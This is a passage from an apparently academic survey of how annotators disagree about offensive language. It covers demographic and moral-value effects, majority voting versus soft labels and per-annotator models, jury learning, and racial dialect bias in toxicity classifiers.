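*D3CODE* uses 4,554 comments from Jigsaw's datasets, about half of them chosen because the original annotators had disagreed. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment on a five-point scale, which the averages suggest ran from 0 to 4. The highest regional averages were 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America. The lowest was 0.80, in both Oceania and the group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Regional differences were somewhat smaller, but still present, among the half of participants who had a short definition of extremely offensive language.

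Many of these gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals. Davani and colleagues calculate that differences between individuals account for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9% and those between regions for 0.7%. The rest presumably reflects the comments themselves and unexplained variation. Individual differences include people's convictions and experiences, but also their habits of using the top or bottom of a scale.

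To find out what sets individuals apart, the researchers gave every annotator a questionnaire on six moral values. Two of these, care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding physical and spiritual contamination), helped to explain the regional differences. A person who scored one point above their country's average on care, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points.

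Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values matter far more than geography, and specifically that a person's own values matter more than those typical of their country. The evidence for the second claim is weak. The estimated effect of a country's average care score was 0.27, larger than the individual effect of 0.14, but with only 21 countries the estimate was too uncertain to be significant. The individual effect also explains only a little of the large variation between individuals.

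Grouping people by their values doesn't clearly produce more cohesive groups than grouping them by region. Davani and colleagues sorted the participants into six clusters with similar moral scores, none of which matched a region, and compared agreement within each group to agreement between that group and everyone else. The most cohesive group was a moral cluster with little concern for purity, with agreement of 0.18 among its members and 0.12 with outsiders. But in two other clusters, members agreed slightly less with each other than with outsiders. Regions were more consistently distinct, though not by much. North Americans scored 0.14 among themselves and 0.11 with the rest of the world. All these figures are close to chance, partly because many of the comments were chosen for being contentious.

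Answers from many groups can also show whose views an existing dataset matches. NLPositionality, a framework by Santy and colleagues, compares a dataset's stored labels with new answers from different social groups. Davani and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own participants. They found that Jigsaw's original labels correlated weakly with the majority answers in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and Western Europe, and least with those in Oceania and the region that includes China. Such a match does not prove that annotators from one region produced the labels. Jigsaw's annotators judged toxicity rather than offensiveness, and regions where people flag few comments will match poorly with any dataset whose annotators flagged many.

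Sap and colleagues compared the scores Jigsaw's Perspective API gave to anti-Black posts with participants' ratings of how racist the posts were. The scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of participants high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of the others. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and they describe the comparison as a pilot.

### Why a group average says little about one person

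The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average holds for each member. Suppose 1,000 queer annotators and 1,000 others read the invented comment "Us queers said this would happen, you clowns", and 30% of the queer annotators and 45% of the others call it toxic. With 2,000 people, a 15-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. But the best guess for any one annotator's answer is "not toxic" in either group, and that guess is right 62.5% of the time overall, whether or not the guesser knows the annotator's group. Group membership accounts for only about 2% of the variation in answers.

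The gap still changes the labels. In a majority vote, three non-queer annotators will label the comment toxic about 43% of the time and three queer annotators about 22% of the time. A panel of two non-queer annotators and one queer annotator would label it toxic 35% of the time. Over thousands of similar comments, all-queer panels would label about half as many toxic as all-non-queer panels would.

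This helps explain experiments in which demographic information was nearly useless for prediction. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans. They trained a model to predict each person's ratings, with an extra component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. If the real groups contained useful information, they should have led to better predictions than the random ones. On ratings by men, the model scored 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones (F1, averaged over the two answers). On ratings by women, it scored 62.3 and 62.4. The difference was not statistically significant for any group.

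One objection is that the model already had other ratings by the same people. If those ratings show that a particular woman is strict, her gender adds little. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Beyond Demographics* by also testing on people whose ratings were not in the training data. They trained a version of Llama 3 on five datasets, including offensiveness ratings and the smaller DICES set, and gave it each annotator's age, gender, race and education. This improved predictions for annotators in the training data, though an arbitrary ID number for each person improved them more. The gain was negligible for new annotators. The model had mostly learned to identify individuals by rare combinations of traits. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as a number would.

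These experiments are strong evidence against guessing a person's answer from four census categories, but weaker evidence against choosing annotators by group. This is because a gap can be real and important yet add nothing to the accuracy of a guess, as in the example of the 2,000 annotators. Most of the texts were also not about the groups in question, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to help more when the texts mention the groups that the model represents.

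Maurer and colleagues looked for that kind of interaction between reader and text. Their statistical model gives each annotator a personal baseline, so that a few strict people can't make a whole group look strict. In two of the four datasets, no annotator trait predicted ratings by itself, but combinations did. In one of the two, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In the other, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, and the reverse was true among liberals, so a simple comparison by age would show little.

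The researchers also split the *D3CODE* participants into two random halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. A team that repeats a project with new annotators of the same ages, genders and countries should expect some of its findings about groups to change. However, the method may be too strict. It includes as many as 5,264 possible effects and shrinks small or uncertain ones towards zero, so it could miss a modest but real difference between groups.

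### How much of a split belongs to groups

Some comments split annotators into camps instead of spreading their ratings evenly along the scale. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, asked how often those camps correspond to demographic groups. Their measure of polarisation is 0 when ratings gather around a single peak and close to 1 when there are two separate peaks of similar height. If women all answer 1 and men all answer 5, neither group is polarised, but the whole set is completely polarised, and a random mixture of men and women would be polarised too. The researchers therefore compared polarisation within each demographic group with polarisation within random groups of the same size, using four datasets, including both DICES sets and the 571-post study by Sap and colleagues.

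Some comments stayed polarised however the researchers grouped the annotators, which they call inherent polarisation. This occurred only in the two datasets with about five or six annotators per comment. In DICES, some group always agreed, but this was almost guaranteed because a group needed only three members, and among more than 70 raters choosing from three answers, at least three must give the same one. The finding is therefore better evidence of the limits of using about five annotators than of whether a split has a social cause.

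Race or ethnicity had a significant effect in three of the four datasets, and gender in two. Most of the scores were small, below 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. The largest, 0.53 for transgender annotators, is based on only 31 observations. The meaning of a positive or negative score is also unclear. Under the printed formula, a positive score means that a group's members are more divided than a random group, but in the accompanying explanation it means that the group disagrees with everyone else. African American raters scored above zero in one DICES set and below it in the other. The safest reading is that some groups are more or less united than chance would predict, so race and gender are related to disagreements among annotators but do not account for most of them.

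Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also estimate how many annotators such an analysis needs. Reliability improved quickly as the first annotators were added, but only slightly beyond 20 per comment. Only DICES has enough raters to test this. Its conversations are less polarising than ordinary online comments, so other data may need more annotators.

### What recruiting by demographics can secure

Recruiting annotators from a particular group guarantees that the group's answers are in the data, provided that the team stores each answer separately and records who gave it. It also changes the labels on texts that groups judge differently, if enough of the annotators come from that group. In the invented-comment example, one queer annotator on a panel of three made much less difference than three did.

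An annotator pool that matches the census still gives small groups few readers per comment. If 5% of the pool is queer and 20 people read each comment, the average comment has one queer reader. Maurer and colleagues suggest spending the budget unevenly instead, for instance by having many women of different backgrounds rate texts with slurs against women, and fewer people rate texts that hardly anyone disputes. It is a separate decision whether the answers of in-group annotators should become the standard for everyone.

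Demographic quotas don't guarantee that annotators hold a particular belief or have a particular kind of knowledge. A team can test whether annotators understand African American English, and can ask about their beliefs to learn how those shaped the labels. Sap and colleagues recommend collecting these beliefs and publishing them with the data, and their 571-post study shows that asking one question per belief is feasible.

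*Selecting* people by their answers is more contentious. If a team excludes everyone who scores high on racist beliefs, it has partly decided what counts as racist before anyone reads a post. That can be reasonable when annotators are supposed to apply a written policy that takes the same position, but it would be misleading in a dataset presented as a record of what the public finds offensive.

A quota also can't make one person speak for a group. A team might recruit Carla because she is queer and expect her to recognise friendly teasing, but 30% of the queer annotators in the example called the same comment toxic. If the team had recruited one of them instead, the dataset would contain a queer annotator's judgement that the comment is toxic, which would be just as genuine as Carla's judgement that it isn't.

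## How several people's answers become one label

A classifier usually learns from one label per text, so a team with several people's answers has to combine them or find a way to train on all of them. Most teams take a majority vote or an average. Voting is a good way to remove careless mistakes, but it also removes minority opinions.

### Majority votes and small groups

Suppose a comment has a correct label, and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability p. A panel of three gets it wrong if all three do, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives the panel's error rate:

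q = 3p² − 2p³

If each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time.

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 20% of annotators sincerely find a comment toxic. By the same formula, a panel labels the comment toxic about 10% of the time. Over thousands of such comments, about 20% of the answers but only about 10% of the labels would be "toxic". *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites work that makes the same point, that majority voting moves the estimate away from the population's true average because it always discards the less popular answers.

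A small group rarely has enough members on a panel to win the vote. If a group is 13% of the pool and three annotators are drawn at random, 66% of panels (0.87³) contain no member, 30% contain one, and under 5% contain the two or three needed for a majority. A larger panel is more likely to include a member of the group, but members are less likely to form a majority. With five annotators, they do so on just 1.8% of panels.

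A group's share of the annotators changes the labels only where its members answer differently from everyone else. A majority vote favours the most common answer in the pool, and since answers usually vary more within groups than between them, many of those outvoted belong to the largest group. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, argues that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. That is a broader claim than the arithmetic supports, but there is some evidence of a racial effect, as Fleisig and colleagues cite a finding that merged labels agree disproportionately with white annotators.

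Averaging at least preserves the size of a minority. But if everyone in the 13% group finds a comment toxic and nobody else does, the comment's average will be around 0.13, the same as if 13% of annotators had clicked carelessly. A developer who then counts only comments above 0.5 as toxic is effectively using majority voting again.

Voting can also produce contradictory labels even when each annotator is consistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different annotators. Most of one panel finds the phrase offensive and most of the other doesn't, so a classifier learns from two similar sentences with opposite labels.

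Some teams weight the votes by reliability instead. Xu and Jurgens trace this approach to a 1979 method that estimates the true labels, uses them to estimate each annotator's error rates, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats. This reduces the influence of careless workers, but it assumes that every text has one true label. An annotator who recognises friendly teasing that the others miss may therefore look unreliable. A 2025 variant called NUTMEG avoids part of this problem by estimating separate labels for demographic groups.

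### How often panels disagree by chance

Because panels are small, two of them will often give different labels even if their members come from the same population. If each annotator flags a comment with probability p, a panel of three flags it with probability q, from the formula above. Two panels disagree if one flags the comment and the other doesn't, which can happen in two ways:

P(disagreement) = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

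| Chance that one annotator flags the comment | Chance that a panel of three does | Chance that two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 22% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a researcher reports that queer and non-queer panels gave different labels to 25% of comments. If about 30% of annotators in either group would flag each of these comments, two panels from the *same* group would disagree on 34%. Any reported gap between groups therefore needs to be compared with the disagreement expected between panels from the same group. That baseline has to reflect how opinion splits on each comment, not just the average. If everyone flags 30% of the comments and nobody flags the rest, the average is still 30%, but panels never disagree.

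A real difference can be hard to see in such figures. In the earlier example, 30% of queer annotators and 45% of others called the invented comment toxic. Two queer panels would disagree about it 34% of the time, two non-queer panels 49% of the time, and a queer and a non-queer panel 46% of the time. Mixed pairs would therefore disagree less often than pairs of non-queer panels, despite the 15-point gap between the groups. The difference is clearer in the direction of the disagreements. In 33% of mixed pairs, only the non-queer panel would flag the comment, and in 12%, only the queer panel would. These two figures would be equal if the groups did not differ in opinion.

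In *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) describe 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration that three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people labelled for hate speech. Whenever the two groups split completely, all three Muslim immigrants saw hate speech and the other three people didn't. That is unlikely to be random, but with only three people in each group, it could reflect how strict these individuals were rather than a difference between the wider groups.

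With a larger pool, a permutation test can help separate group differences from chance. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) divide the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio near 1 means that membership makes little difference. To test whether each part of this ratio could be due to chance, they shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators and recalculate the agreement. After many shuffles, they count how often random groups produce a more extreme value than the real group. Each person's answers stay together, so the test allows for some annotators being much stricter than others. Testing dozens of groups will still produce a few false positives, so *GRASP* reports results with and without a correction.

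### Keeping every answer

Perspectivism is the practice of keeping annotators' differing answers as data instead of merging them into one. The simplest way is to publish every answer for each text, with an anonymous number for the person who gave it. Leonardelli and colleagues collected four such datasets for a public contest on learning from disagreement. Annotators were unanimous on 86% of the items in a set of conversations with chatbots, but on only 42% in a set of tweets, many of which the dataset's makers had selected as likely to be divisive. Anyone using these datasets can still take a majority vote or combine the answers in another way.

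Many of the differing answers may be mistakes, a concern that Fleisig and colleagues take seriously. Teams have long used agreement as a test of quality, and without it they need another way to tell spam from a minority opinion. They could use control texts and repeated items, check how long people took, or train annotators beforehand. A person who gives the same unpopular answer twice probably isn't guessing, though they may have misunderstood the question. These checks are imperfect, but improving them is better than voting, which discards minority opinions along with mistakes.

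Publishing each annotator's answers separately also creates a privacy risk, especially when the data includes annotators' traits, such as race and sexuality. A team can reduce that risk by publishing fewer traits, but other researchers can then study fewer groups.

### Training on the split

A soft label is the share of annotators who gave each answer, so the invented comment's soft label is 0.67 toxic and 0.33 not toxic. Training uses the same kind of loss as a reward model. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when P, the predicted probability of "toxic", is 0.67. With the majority label, the loss is −log(P), which keeps falling until P reaches 1, so the classifier learns to be certain about a comment its annotators disagreed about.

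Three answers are a poor estimate of opinion on any one comment. If 30% of people would call it toxic, the soft label will be 0 on 34% of panels and at least 0.67 on 22%. Over many similar comments, these errors cancel out and the soft labels average the correct 0.30, while the majority labels average 0.22.

The practical objection to soft labels is that a platform must either keep or remove a comment, even when annotators split 67% to 33%. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that most systems still have to produce a single output, and that researchers have few ways to judge it except by comparing it with a majority label. A predicted split still lets developers decide later, and more openly, how to turn disagreement into a single output. A platform could remove everything above 0.7, send comments between 0.3 and 0.7 to a moderator, and change these limits without collecting new labels. However,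 a soft label doesn't show which annotators disagreed.

### Predicting each annotator or group

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues instead trained a model to predict each annotator's answer. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. About three of the 18 annotators had labelled each post as hate speech or not. A shared language model converts each post into 768 numbers, and each annotator has a small layer, called a head, that uses these numbers to predict that person's label. Training on a post updates the shared model and only the heads of the people who labelled it. For a new post, all 18 heads predict a label, and the majority prediction becomes the final label.

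This method delays the vote until after training. Its F1 score against the annotators' majority labels was slightly higher, at 59.5 compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. When it flagged a post, it was right 59% of the time rather than 50%, but it caught only 60% of the hateful posts rather than 69%. A platform mainly worried about missing abuse might prefer the model trained on majority labels.

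The heads may be most useful for identifying doubtful cases. The variance of their predictions averaged 0.05 for posts the model labelled correctly and 0.17 for posts it got wrong (an even split gives 0.25). A platform could send high-variance posts to a moderator.

Each head needs many training examples, and crowd workers often label only a few dozen texts, which is far too few. On a set of Reddit posts labelled for emotions by 82 annotators, the method did better than majority-label training on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 answers each, it did better on four, though mostly by margins within the normal variation between training runs.

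One solution is to give each group a head. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, did this for Asian, Black, Latinx and white annotators. Their model also has a head for each of these groups as the target of a post. It adds the outputs of one annotator head and one target head, so it needs eight heads rather than one for each of the 16 pairs. The user then chooses a weight for each annotator group, and the weights add up to 1:

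P(hateful) = sum over annotator groups of (weight × predicted probability that the group calls the post hateful)

The weights can depend on whom the post is about. In the experiments, the researchers gave all the weight to the targeted group, so a post about Asian people got the label the model predicted Asian annotators would give it. F1, averaged over the groups, was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a model that received the annotator's group as extra words in the text and 0.49 for one that received only the target group. The share of hateful posts caught also varied less, with a gap of 0.17 between the highest and lowest groups, compared with 0.23 and 0.29 for the other models. When software predicted whom a post was about, F1 fell to 0.59, still the highest of the three.

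These are substantial gains, but neither comparison model used random groups. When Orlikowski and colleagues included that control, group information appeared nearly useless, so some of the improvement here may come from the model's design rather than from the groups. The model still missed 47% of the hateful posts about Asian people. The researchers also had to leave out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people for lack of examples, so the method is hardest to use for the groups that a majority vote is most likely to ignore.

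### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer decide whose votes count. Their data consist of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The annotators also gave their gender, race, political affiliation and other traits. The system works as follows:

1. The developer describes who should fill each of 12 seats, for example four Black women, four conservatives and four people of any background.
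2. Software picks annotators at random who fit the descriptions.
3. A model predicts how each of them would rate a new comment, using the text, the person's traits and what it has learned from their earlier ratings.
4. The software averages the 12 predicted ratings, repeats the process with 100 juries, and takes the median result as the verdict.

The developer also learns how many of the 100 juries would have decided differently, and can search for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict. The makeup can vary with the subject, for instance by including more women when the comment is about women.

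The predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. A version that used the annotators' traits but not their individual identities was off by 0.81. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals. The improvement was largest where the standard classifier was least accurate. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

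Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, to find out whom they would choose. The share of non-white people in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original annotator pool, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. Compared with a standard classifier, these juries changed an average of 13.6% of the labels, more often on comments that had divided the original annotators. Some of these changes may have come from the different model rather than the choice of jurors, because the researchers did not compare the juries with one that matched the original pool.

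Changing the jury's makeup matters only if the majority in one group disagrees with the majority in another. Most queer annotators and most others considered the invented comment harmless, so under a simple majority rule, the typical jury would judge it harmless whatever its makeup. The makeup would matter much more for a comment that 70% of one group and 30% of another found toxic.

Choosing a jury is a political decision, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge. They warn that a developer could exclude the people under attack, or select racist jurors and get a racist classifier. A platform could also blame the jury for its own decisions. But they argue that every classifier already has an implicit jury. In their data it was 74% white, and nobody had openly chosen it. They recommend that platforms publish the makeup of their juries so that people can object. This is a good reply to the complaint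 that their method brings politics into moderation, but it doesn't establish who should be on the jury. A platform could allocate seats by population, equally between groups, or according to who suffers most abuse, and we can't tell which is fairest from how accurate the predictions are.

The jurors also differ from those in a court because they never see the comment or talk to each other. In a real discussion, Carla could explain how queer people use the word "queers", and Ana might change her mind. The model can only predict what Ana would have answered on her own.

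### Scoring predictions of disagreement

A classifier can score well on ordinary accuracy measures and still disagree with many people. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 against majority labels, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.73 when the answers of annotators outside the majority counted too.

The contests on learning from disagreement have tried several alternatives. In 2023, Leonardelli and colleagues mainly used cross-entropy, the loss used for training on soft labels. A lower score is better, but the best possible score depends on the data. A perfect prediction scores 0 on a unanimous comment and 0.67 on one that splits five annotators three to two. The winning scores were 0.185 for the chatbot conversations and 0.472 for the divisive tweets. Because the tweets divided annotators more, this difference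 doesn't show that systems were worse at predicting opinions about them.

For the next contest, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues switched to measures on which a perfect prediction always scores 0 (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). One measure adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If annotators split 0.67 to 0.33 and a system predicts 0.5 to 0.5, the distance is about 0.33. Another is the percentage of individual answers that a system gets wrong. The table shows results for 18,778 short online exchanges in nine languages, which annotators had marked as ironic or not.

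| System | Distance from the actual split | Individual answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.42 | 29% |
| Always predicting the most common result | 0.52 | 32% |
| Random guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

The best system was clearly better at predicting how people would split, but only slightly better at predicting each person's answer. None of the 2025 datasets concerned offensive language, so these results are only indirect evidence about toxicity. The test was also favourable, because every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data. The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier answers helped a lot and that demographic details hardly helped. Another team, using a smaller model, did improve its predictions by including nationality and ethnicity.

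Scores like these measure how well a system predicts people's answers, but they don't determine whose answers should prevail. Xu and Jurgens similarly criticize fairness evaluations in this field because most studies report that a model works better for some groups than for others without defining what result would count as fair.

### When the annotators are experts

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether replacing the crowd with experts avoids these problems. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored 360 answers by language models to invented messages about mental health. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm.

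Agreement was poor on all eight. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor. The psychiatrists differed more over answers about suicidal thoughts or hallucinations, which are among the most dangerous subjects, than over answers about attention disorders.

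The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether answers made a chatbot's limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in interviews that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which doesn't follow either psychiatrist's standard.

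Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession. The low correlations also make the disagreement look larger than it was in rating points. Most answers got fairly good ratings, which left little real variation to detect, and individual ratings typically differed from the average by only about half a point. But the interviews are convincing evidence that carelessness did not cause at least this dispute.

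More training might have made the psychiatrists agree, but only by having one adopt another's standard. It would be better to ask them two factual questions, whether the answer states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. They could probably agree on both, and the developer would then have to decide openly which of these a safe answer needs.

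## What classifiers learn to flag from the labels

A classifier learns to use whatever features of a text predict its label, whether or not they are why annotators chose that label. One of the simplest kinds gives each word a weight and flags a text if the weights of its words add up to more than some threshold. Training raises a word's weight if the word appears mostly in texts labeled "toxic". This happens when annotators object to the word, when researchers found their abusive texts by searching for it, or when people who use it also tend to use other words that annotators dislike. A classifier can learn to treat the spelling and grammar of a dialect as signs of toxicity in the same way.

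### African American English in two Twitter datasets

In late 2018, Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English (AAE), a score of 95%. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced such errors to the labels in two widely used tweet datasets, one that Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues had collected in 2017 with HateBase terms and one from Founta and colleagues.

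Neither dataset recorded who wrote the tweets, so the researchers used a language model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE or in "white-aligned" English. The model had learned from census data and 60 million geotagged tweets which words are typical of areas with many Black or many white residents.

In the HateBase tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the Founta tweets, it correlated at 0.35 with "abusive". Both correlations remained when the researchers excluded all tweets containing a given word, so no single word explained them. The Founta tweets also showed a weaker correlation of 0.14 with "hateful", but it fell to 0.05 when the researchers excluded tweets containing the form of the N-word that ends in "-a", which many African Americans use casually.

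Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. The one trained on the HateBase tweets was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). But among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The table shows how both can be true, using illustrative group sizes and error rates that match the published ones.

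| Out of 1,000 tweets in each group | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled offensive | 920 | 600 |
| Not labelled offensive | 80 | 400 |
| Not labelled offensive, but classified as offensive | 37 | 36 |
| All other errors | 20 | 89 |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| False positive rate for "offensive" | 46% | 9% |

The classifier flags harmless tweets as offensive at about the same rate in both groups, but only 80 of the AAE tweets are harmless. A program that called every AAE tweet offensive would be right 92% of the time, so training for accuracy does little to make the classifier distinguish harmless AAE tweets from offensive ones.

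The dataset has few harmless examples of AAE because the search collected only tweets containing a HateBase term. Ordinary AAE without such terms never reached the annotators. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that 97% of the AAE tweets in the test data were labeled "offensive" or "hate speech", and only 49 had neither label.

That count also makes the 46.3% figure harder to interpret. Tweets "not labelled offensive" include those labelled hate speech, which may well outnumber the 49 harmless ones, so some of the errors could be hate speech that the classifier called merely offensive. The Founta tweets show a similar gap (26.0% against 4.5% for "abusive"), and their shortage of harmless AAE tweets was less severe, with 29% labelled harmless.

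In a separate collection of 56 million tweets, the HateBase classifier gave tweets in African American English (AAE) an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In another collection, where users had stated their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. The gap is probably smaller there because many African Americans tweet in AAE only sometimes or never. The second result is more convincing because it doesn't rely on guessing anyone's dialect from word lists.

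Nobody had labelled the tweets in these collections, however, so to call the gap a bias, Sap and colleagues have to assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect. They acknowledge this assumption and say that testing it would take a deep understanding of each community's norms for swearing and insults.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

The annotators of both datasets had seen only the text of each tweet. To find out whether more information would have changed their answers, Sap and colleagues collected new ratings of 1,351 tweets from three groups of crowd workers. The control group saw only the text. The second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the third saw the text and the author's likely race. Five workers in each group judged each tweet, answering "no" (0), "maybe" (0.5) or "yes" (1) to two questions.

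| Average rating of AAE tweets | Text alone | With likely dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Is it offensive to you? | 0.33 | not significantly different | 0.25 |

The share of workers who answered "yes" when asked whether a tweet could offend anyone fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when the task included the dialect, and to 30.1% when it included the race. Either small addition cut the share by more than a fifth, although the tweets and the question stayed the same.

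It is less clear why the answers changed. About 75% of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have wanted not to seem prejudiced. In *Relationality and Offensive Speech*, Amironesei and Díaz (2023) also ask whether workers reread the tweets by the norms of AAE or were afraid of looking racist. A simpler explanation for some of the effect may be that workers just followed the instructions, which said that the N-word ending in "-a" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE.

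Applying the rule may be good enough for a dataset maker, if the rule is right. The experiment couldn't establish that, because it had no ratings by AAE speakers for comparison. The published results also cover only AAE tweets, so they don't show whether the extra instructions made workers more lenient about other tweets too.

### The same gap in five datasets

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) looked for the gap in five collections of tweets. Two of the three had helped to build the HateBase dataset. They trained a simple word-weight classifier on each collection, then ran all five classifiers on tweets by users who mostly wrote in AAE and tweets by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English, as estimated by the same language model. The table gives the share of tweets to which each classifier assigned a label.

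| Training data | Label | AAE users | White-aligned users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (2016), labelled by activists | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| HateBase tweets (2017) | hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| HateBase tweets (2017) | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and colleagues (2017) | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
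| Founta and colleagues (2018) | hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta and colleagues (2018) | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The only significant gap in the other direction was for racism in Waseem and Hovy's data, and the classifier gave that label to at most 0.3% of either group's tweets. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the data in the second row, but the classifier trained on them still called AAE users' tweets sexist twice as often as the other group's, so committed annotators may not be enough to solve the problem.

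To test whether a few words explained the gap, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the "-a" form of the N-word. The HateBase classifier labelled more than 99% of them hate speech or offensive in both groups, and was slightly more likely to choose hate speech when the user wrote in white-aligned English. It therefore treated the word nearly the same way in both groups, but AAE users used it 15 times as often (in 2.25% of tweets, against 0.15%).

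This word can explain only part of the overall gap, however. The classifier flagged about 22% of AAE users' tweets and 8% of the other group's, a difference of roughly 14 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing this word or "bitch", the two words would explain only a little over 3 of those points. The rest must come from other swearwords, harmless features of the dialect, or real differences in how often the two groups write offensive tweets. Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule out such real differences. They also point out that the model for estimating dialect may rely on some of the words the classifiers treat as abusive.

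### Names of minorities as false signals

Classifiers can learn to treat words for minorities as signs of toxicity, even in standard English. According to Davidson and colleagues, Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that an early version of Perspective API gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The model had learned from Wikipedia comments in which "gay" was often an insult. Dixon and colleagues called the problem "false positive bias" and proposed rebalancing the training data so that such words also appear in enough harmless comments.

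The rates in Civil Comments (28% toxic among comments that mention gay people, 8% overall) show how strong the signal can be. In terms of odds:

(0.28 / 0.72) / (0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 4.5

If a classifier's only evidence is that a comment mentions gay people, it should multiply the odds that the comment is toxic by about 4.5. This association exists in the data, and using it improves average accuracy. Using it becomes unfair when there is too little other evidence, as with a short, neutral sentence, and the mention alone pushes the score over the threshold.

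*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect in a stronger classifier trained on the Founta tweets. The classifier wrongly flagged 10.2% of harmless tweets that contained a neutral word for a minority, such as "gay" or "Muslim", and 64.7% of those that contained a swearword. For slurs, including reclaimed ones, the rate was 85.7%, but the published percentages suggest that this figure is based on only about 14 harmless tweets.

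Swearing is therefore a much stronger trigger than naming a group. But group names are harder to avoid than swearing for people who want their comments to stay up. A gay man, for example, can hardly discuss his life without words like "gay".

### Reclaimed slurs and friendly insults

A list of words can't capture how some communities use insults. In *mock impoliteness*, friends insult each other on the understanding that neither means it. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) compared Perspective API's scores for tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists. Many of the drag queens' accounts were rated more toxic than those of the white nationalists. In one tweet, a drag queen congratulated another on a television appearance by writing that she was "so proud of this bitch". A racist tweet could score low if its language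 was polite.

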